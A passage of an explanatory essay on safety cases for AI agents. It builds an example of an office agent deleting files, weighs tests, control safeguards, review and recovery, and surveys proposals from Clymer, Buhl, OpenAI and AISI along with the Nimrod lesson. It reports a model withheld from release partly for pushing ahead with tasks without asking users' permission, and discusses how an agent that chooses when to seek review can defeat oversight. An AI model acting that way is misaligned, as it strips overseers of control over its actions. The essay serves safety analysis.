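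But the objection doesn't apply to every kind of inspection. The proof about the Pentium's table followed from the table's contents and covered every pair of numbers, so it didn't have to generalise from a sample of divisions. If researchers could derive an agent's behaviour from its parameters in the same way, the result would hold in situations nobody had tried. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, so premise 4 remains true of the office agent. But Arvan needs premise 4 to be true of all possible research, not just current research.

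Even a complete explanation of the network would leave some mistakes possible. An agent that always acts on its best estimate of what the manager wants can still estimate wrongly, as it might with the decoys, but that would be an ordinary error of judgement. A mistake is a literal misinterpretation only if the agent makes it because it is following the wording. Inspection can give direct evidence of that cause, whereas behaviour gives only indirect evidence.

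Inspection can also help even when it falls far short of proof. In the earlier example, tests with archives in folders called "Legal" could not raise the probability of the intended reading above 85.7 per cent, because the other 14.3 per cent belonged to the hybrid that is literal everywhere else. Suppose researchers search the network for any dependence on folder names, using a method that would detect the hybrid's dependence four times in five and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the probability of the intended reading rises to 96.8 per cent.

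## Safety cases

In the last example, searching the network made the tester more confident than her tests alone could. People who write *safety cases* combine evidence in this way to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They answer the argument against testing by saying that nobody should have expected tests alone to show that a system is safe enough. Tests are only part of what a developer knows, and the firm that buys the office agent mainly wants to keep its files, however the agent interprets an instruction.

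Safety cases come from industries where accidents kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that energy, petrochemical and transport companies used to show that their products were safe by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without ever assessing the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways now often need a regulator to approve their safety case to get a licence.

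A safety case has five main ingredients:

- The *claims* state what the developer wants to establish. The top claim is about an outcome, such as a low risk of losing important files. "We tested the agent with the best available methods" would not do, because it describes only what the developer did.
- The *evidence* includes test results, proofs, records of use and expert reports.
- The *arguments* explain why the evidence supports the claims, and why the smaller claims together support the top one.
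- The *conditions of use* specify which version of the system the case covers, who may use it and for what.
- The *defeaters* are recorded doubts about any of the other four, along with the developer's answers.

### A case for clearing out marketing folders

Suppose the developer wants to sell the office agent to firms that need to clear out their marketing folders. Her top claim is that the agent will not permanently delete a file that its owner needs. She restricts the case to one version of the agent, to marketing folders, and to firms that keep deleted files in a holding area for 90 days. Four safeguards support the claim:

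1. **Tests.** The agent made no mistakes on 300 simulated drives where the literal and intended readings conflict. By the rule of three, it misreads at most 1 per cent of such cases. If the readings conflict in one clean-up in ten, that makes at most one misreading in 1,000 clean-ups.
2. **Folder limits.** A small program outside the agent blocks any attempt to touch a file outside the marketing folders. The developer has proved that the program does this.
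3. **Review.** An employee must approve any unusual clean-up, such as one that would remove more than 1,000 files or any signed document.
4. **Recovery.** The agent can't erase anything. It can only move files to the holding area, where their owners have 90 days to restore them.

A needed file is then lost for good only if it is in a marketing folder, the agent selects it, no reviewer stops the deletion, and nobody misses it for 90 days. The developer only has to show that this combination is rare enough, not that the agent never misreads an instruction.

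The table shows what happens to each safeguard if the agent meets a situation that nobody foresaw and follows its instructions literally when it shouldn't.

| Safeguard | Does it still hold? | What else could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | No, because the tests gave no evidence about this situation | Test drives that don't resemble real ones |
| Folder limits | Yes | A needed file in a marketing folder |
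| Review | Only if something other than the agent decides which clean-ups are unusual | A reviewer who also takes the file for clutter |
| Recovery | Yes | A needed file that nobody misses for 90 days |

The review is the easiest to get wrong. If the agent decides when to ask for approval, an agent that sees nothing odd about deleting a contract won't ask, and the review fails along with the tests. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided in September 2026 not to release. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, one reason was that the model would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission. A fixed rule about signed documents doesn't depend on the agent's judgement about when to ask.

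Even safeguards that don't depend on the agent can fail together. Suppose a firm exhibits at a trade fair every two years. Nobody has opened the banner designs in its marketing folder for 14 months, so the agent removes them. The reviewer, who joined the firm last year, sees some old banners in the summary and approves. Six months later, when the firm starts preparing for the next fair, the holding area has already erased them. The folder limits never applied, and the other safeguards all failed because the firm needs the files only every two years.

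This can make a large difference to the numbers. Suppose the agent misreads one instruction in 1,000, and that one misreading in ten gets past the folder limits, one in five gets past the review, and one in ten goes unnoticed for 90 days. If these failures are unrelated, a firm loses a needed file in

0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.000002

of its clean-ups, or two in a million. But the misreadings that get past the folder limits may be the same ones that reviewers approve and owners don't notice. The rate is then one in 10,000, which is 50 times higher. As with two agents that check each other's work, the developer can use the lower figure only if she has evidence that the failures are unrelated.

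### What AI researchers and companies have proposed

Most proposals for AI safety cases concern catastrophes rather than lost files, but arguments about either have the same structure. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues divide these arguments into four kinds. An *inability* argument is that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, as with a program that can list files but not move them. A *control* argument relies on measures around the system, such as the folder limits. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the system behaves well even though it could do harm. A *deference* argument relies on a credible AI adviser that judges the system safe.

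Clymer and colleagues present these arguments roughly in the order in which developers will need them as AI becomes more powerful. Inability and control arguments can hold even if the system misreads an instruction. A trustworthiness argument for the office agent depends on the agent reading its instructions correctly in new situations, which tests can't guarantee. A deference argument depends on the adviser reading them correctly, and Hossain and colleagues found that leading models often make the same mistakes. So if developers can no longer confine their systems, their safety cases will depend more on correct reading, which is the hardest thing to establish.

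The simpler arguments in the framework also require more than test results. A developer has to define the whole system (the model and whatever surrounds it), state which deployment decision the case is meant to support, and justify her assumptions about how people will use the system.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose objective is to keep the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ a year. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years without such an event to support that figure. Their sketch therefore relies on an inability argument. Experts identify the capabilities the system would need to cause such an event, called "red lines", and evaluations provide evidence that the system hasn't reached them. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for a certain amount of further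 training. Beyond that, it expires and the developer has to write a new one. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound.

Developers and governments have been cautious about how much safety cases can achieve. When Anthropic published sketches of safety cases in 2024, it said a full version could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, and hoped instead for an argument that others could check, ideally with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. In *Safety cases at AISI*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects developers to combine test results with arguments for why their methods work and evidence about the company and the setting where the system will be used. It also wants evidence from a red team, people with good incentives who try to break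 the safeguards. But it thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than today's.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) provides reusable templates, including one for evaluating a system when nobody has a list of correct answers, which is the problem behind Premise 5. Other templates cover model updates and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. The paper applies its approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate bids for contracts, and connects each claim in the safety case to measurements from the live system. The remaining problems it lists include making evaluations reproducible and keeping large safety cases up to date.

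On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

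The guidelines require more than test results. They also cover the quality of the training data, the isolation of the model from outside systems, and live monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu (卜) for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the review would work. A colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case, and OpenAI must have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem undermines it.

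These guidelines would not provide a safety case for the office agent, though. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company. A model may behave safely throughout its training and still misread a customer's instruction a year later. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a new process, and described separate safety reviews before each move from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Like the safeguards on the marketing folders, these layers help only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

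### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel had leaked and an exposed hot pipe had ignited it. BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the official finding that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. It ended in March 2005, about 18 months before the fire.

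In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that had missed the key dangers. In extracts quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he explains that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a matter of paperwork. The ministry hardly questioned the result. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports his criticism that by handing the work to BAE Systems, the ministry had also "outsourced its thinking".

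Critics see this as a danger of the method itself. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments for a system's safety and spend little time making it safe. It interprets the Nimrod report as blaming the use of safety cases for much of the accident.

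Haddon-Cave's conclusion supports a milder reading. He held that proper skill, care and attention in preparing the safety case would have revealed the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. But a method that works only when people are careful still needs something to keep them careful, and four years of work by two large organisations and an independent adviser hadn't been enough.

Some safety engineers also dispute the diagnosis. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a 2014 mailing-list discussion, one contributor objects to using the psychological term for what may be a different problem. He adds that a system may be acceptably safe even if the argument for its safety has serious gaps. He is right, but knowing that the office agent might be safe for reasons nobody has given does little to help a firm decide whether to buy it.

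Critics compare safety cases with rules that require specific precautions, but there is little evidence about which works better. Buhl and colleagues report that few studies have measured whether safety cases work, that such studies are difficult because accidents are rare, and that most practitioners think safety cases do work. The two approaches can be combined for the office agent. A rule could require a holding area for every agent that deletes files, and a safety case could then cover whether 90 days is long enough.

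The Nimrod safety case treated a good record as a reason to stop looking for hazards, and an AI developer could easily repeat that mistake. A developer whose agent has cleaned a thousand drives without drawing a complaint may be tempted to stop looking too, especially after promising a release date. OpenAI's written dissents address this by giving somebody the job of arguing the other side. A dissenter who had to defend the claim "The agent will delete something that marketing needs" would have a good chance of thinking of the trade fair.

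### Confidence figures

Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate confidence in a safety case's top claim from the confidence in each part. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports that Graydon and Holloway examined such methods and found that they sometimes gave implausible results. To see how this could happen, suppose an argument needs four assumptions to be true, and the developer is 99 per cent sure of three of them and 10 per cent sure of the fourth. A method that took the average would give 77 per cent, although the chance that all four are true can't exceed 10 per cent.

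Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a stricter approach called *Assurance 2.0*, reply that the criticism doesn't apply to them. They calculate a figure only after judging the argument valid and sound, and they calculate it conservatively, for example by adding up the doubts. If an argument needs four assumptions and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, her doubts add up to 20 per cent, so she can be at least 80 per cent sure that all four are true, even if the doubts are related.

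However, the arithmetic can't improve the numbers that go into it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values for higher-level claims and recommend using them only for comparisons. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) also notes their argument that no single measurement can capture confidence. The developer could therefore use such figures to decide whether a longer holding period would help more than another 300 tests, but not to show that the risk is below one in 10 million.

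### Doubts that nobody recorded

Bloomfield and Rushby made two main changes to safety cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They thought that safety cases had worked well for traditional systems but were working poorly for new ones, such as autonomous systems based on machine learning.

The first concerns the steps of the argument. In an ordinary safety case, the smaller claims support the larger one without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. The claim that the agent spared the needed files in 300 tests doesn't entail that it will spare them in use. To make this step deductive, the developer has to add a *side claim*, for instance that the tests resemble use in every way that affects how the agent reads an instruction. This is a test hypothesis, written down as Bernot recommended,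 and a reviewer can ask for evidence for it.

The second change is a systematic search for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, and the marketing case has examples of each:

- A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. The trade-fair banners are a reason to think the agent will delete a needed file.
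- An *undermining* defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The person who designed the 300 test drives may also have written the training examples.
- An *undercutting* defeater is a flaw in a step of the argument. Owners can restore a file for 90 days, but it doesn't follow that they will notice it is missing.

The developer then has to refute each defeater or accept it as a *residual doubt*, a risk she considers small enough to tolerate. She could refute the one about the trade fair by keeping deleted files for two and a half years, or accept it because a designer can redraw a few banners in a day. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for a case that is *indefeasible*, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the decision it supports.

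*CoDefeater* (2024) points out that indefeasibility requires a thorough search for doubts, but nobody can search for every possible doubt. Suppose the marketing folder contains one of the decoy files that security teams use to detect intruders. If the test designers didn't think of decoys, they may not think of them when looking for defeaters either. The list of doubts is finite, like the test suite, and a new situation can lie outside both. Commenting on the part of OpenAI's guidelines about whether the list of remaining risks is complete, Mowshowitz similarly writes that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern".

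A broader search helps somewhat. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes workshops where people look for defeaters together, and *CoDefeater* tried using language models to suggest ones that engineers had missed. A security engineer at such a workshop would probably mention the decoys. A language model might too, unless it overlooks the same things as the agent.

A developer can sometimes deal with a situation she hasn't imagined by recording a general assumption. *Defeater Cards* recommends writing down why somebody raised or dismissed each doubt, and which assumptions they relied on. Suppose a reviewer asks whether anything besides the marketing staff depends on these files, and the developer dismisses the question because she assumes only employees use them. She has never heard of decoys, but if she records that assumption, a security engineer who reads it later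 can tell her it is false, and so can the firm that installs a decoy next year. The record is useful only if someone who knows about the change also reads the safety case.

The developer can also choose safeguards that work whatever the cause of the mistake. The holding area protects a contract whether the agent misread the instruction, confused two file names or had a bug, so nobody has to list those causes first. But it doesn't prevent immediate harm, such as disabling the alarm by moving a decoy. She therefore still needs to ask which kinds of harm could happen within the 90 days, though there may be far fewer of those than ways to misread an instruction.

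The remaining doubts have to come from watching the system in use. To test the claim that owners notice within 90 days that a needed file is gone, the developer could use the live measurements that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recommends and record how long after each clean-up owners restore their files. If nearly all of them do so in the first week, the claim looks reasonable for files in regular use. If many restore files on the 85th or 89th day, others are probably looking for theirs on the 95th and finding them gone. The developer should then stop emptying the holding area until she has revised the safety case.
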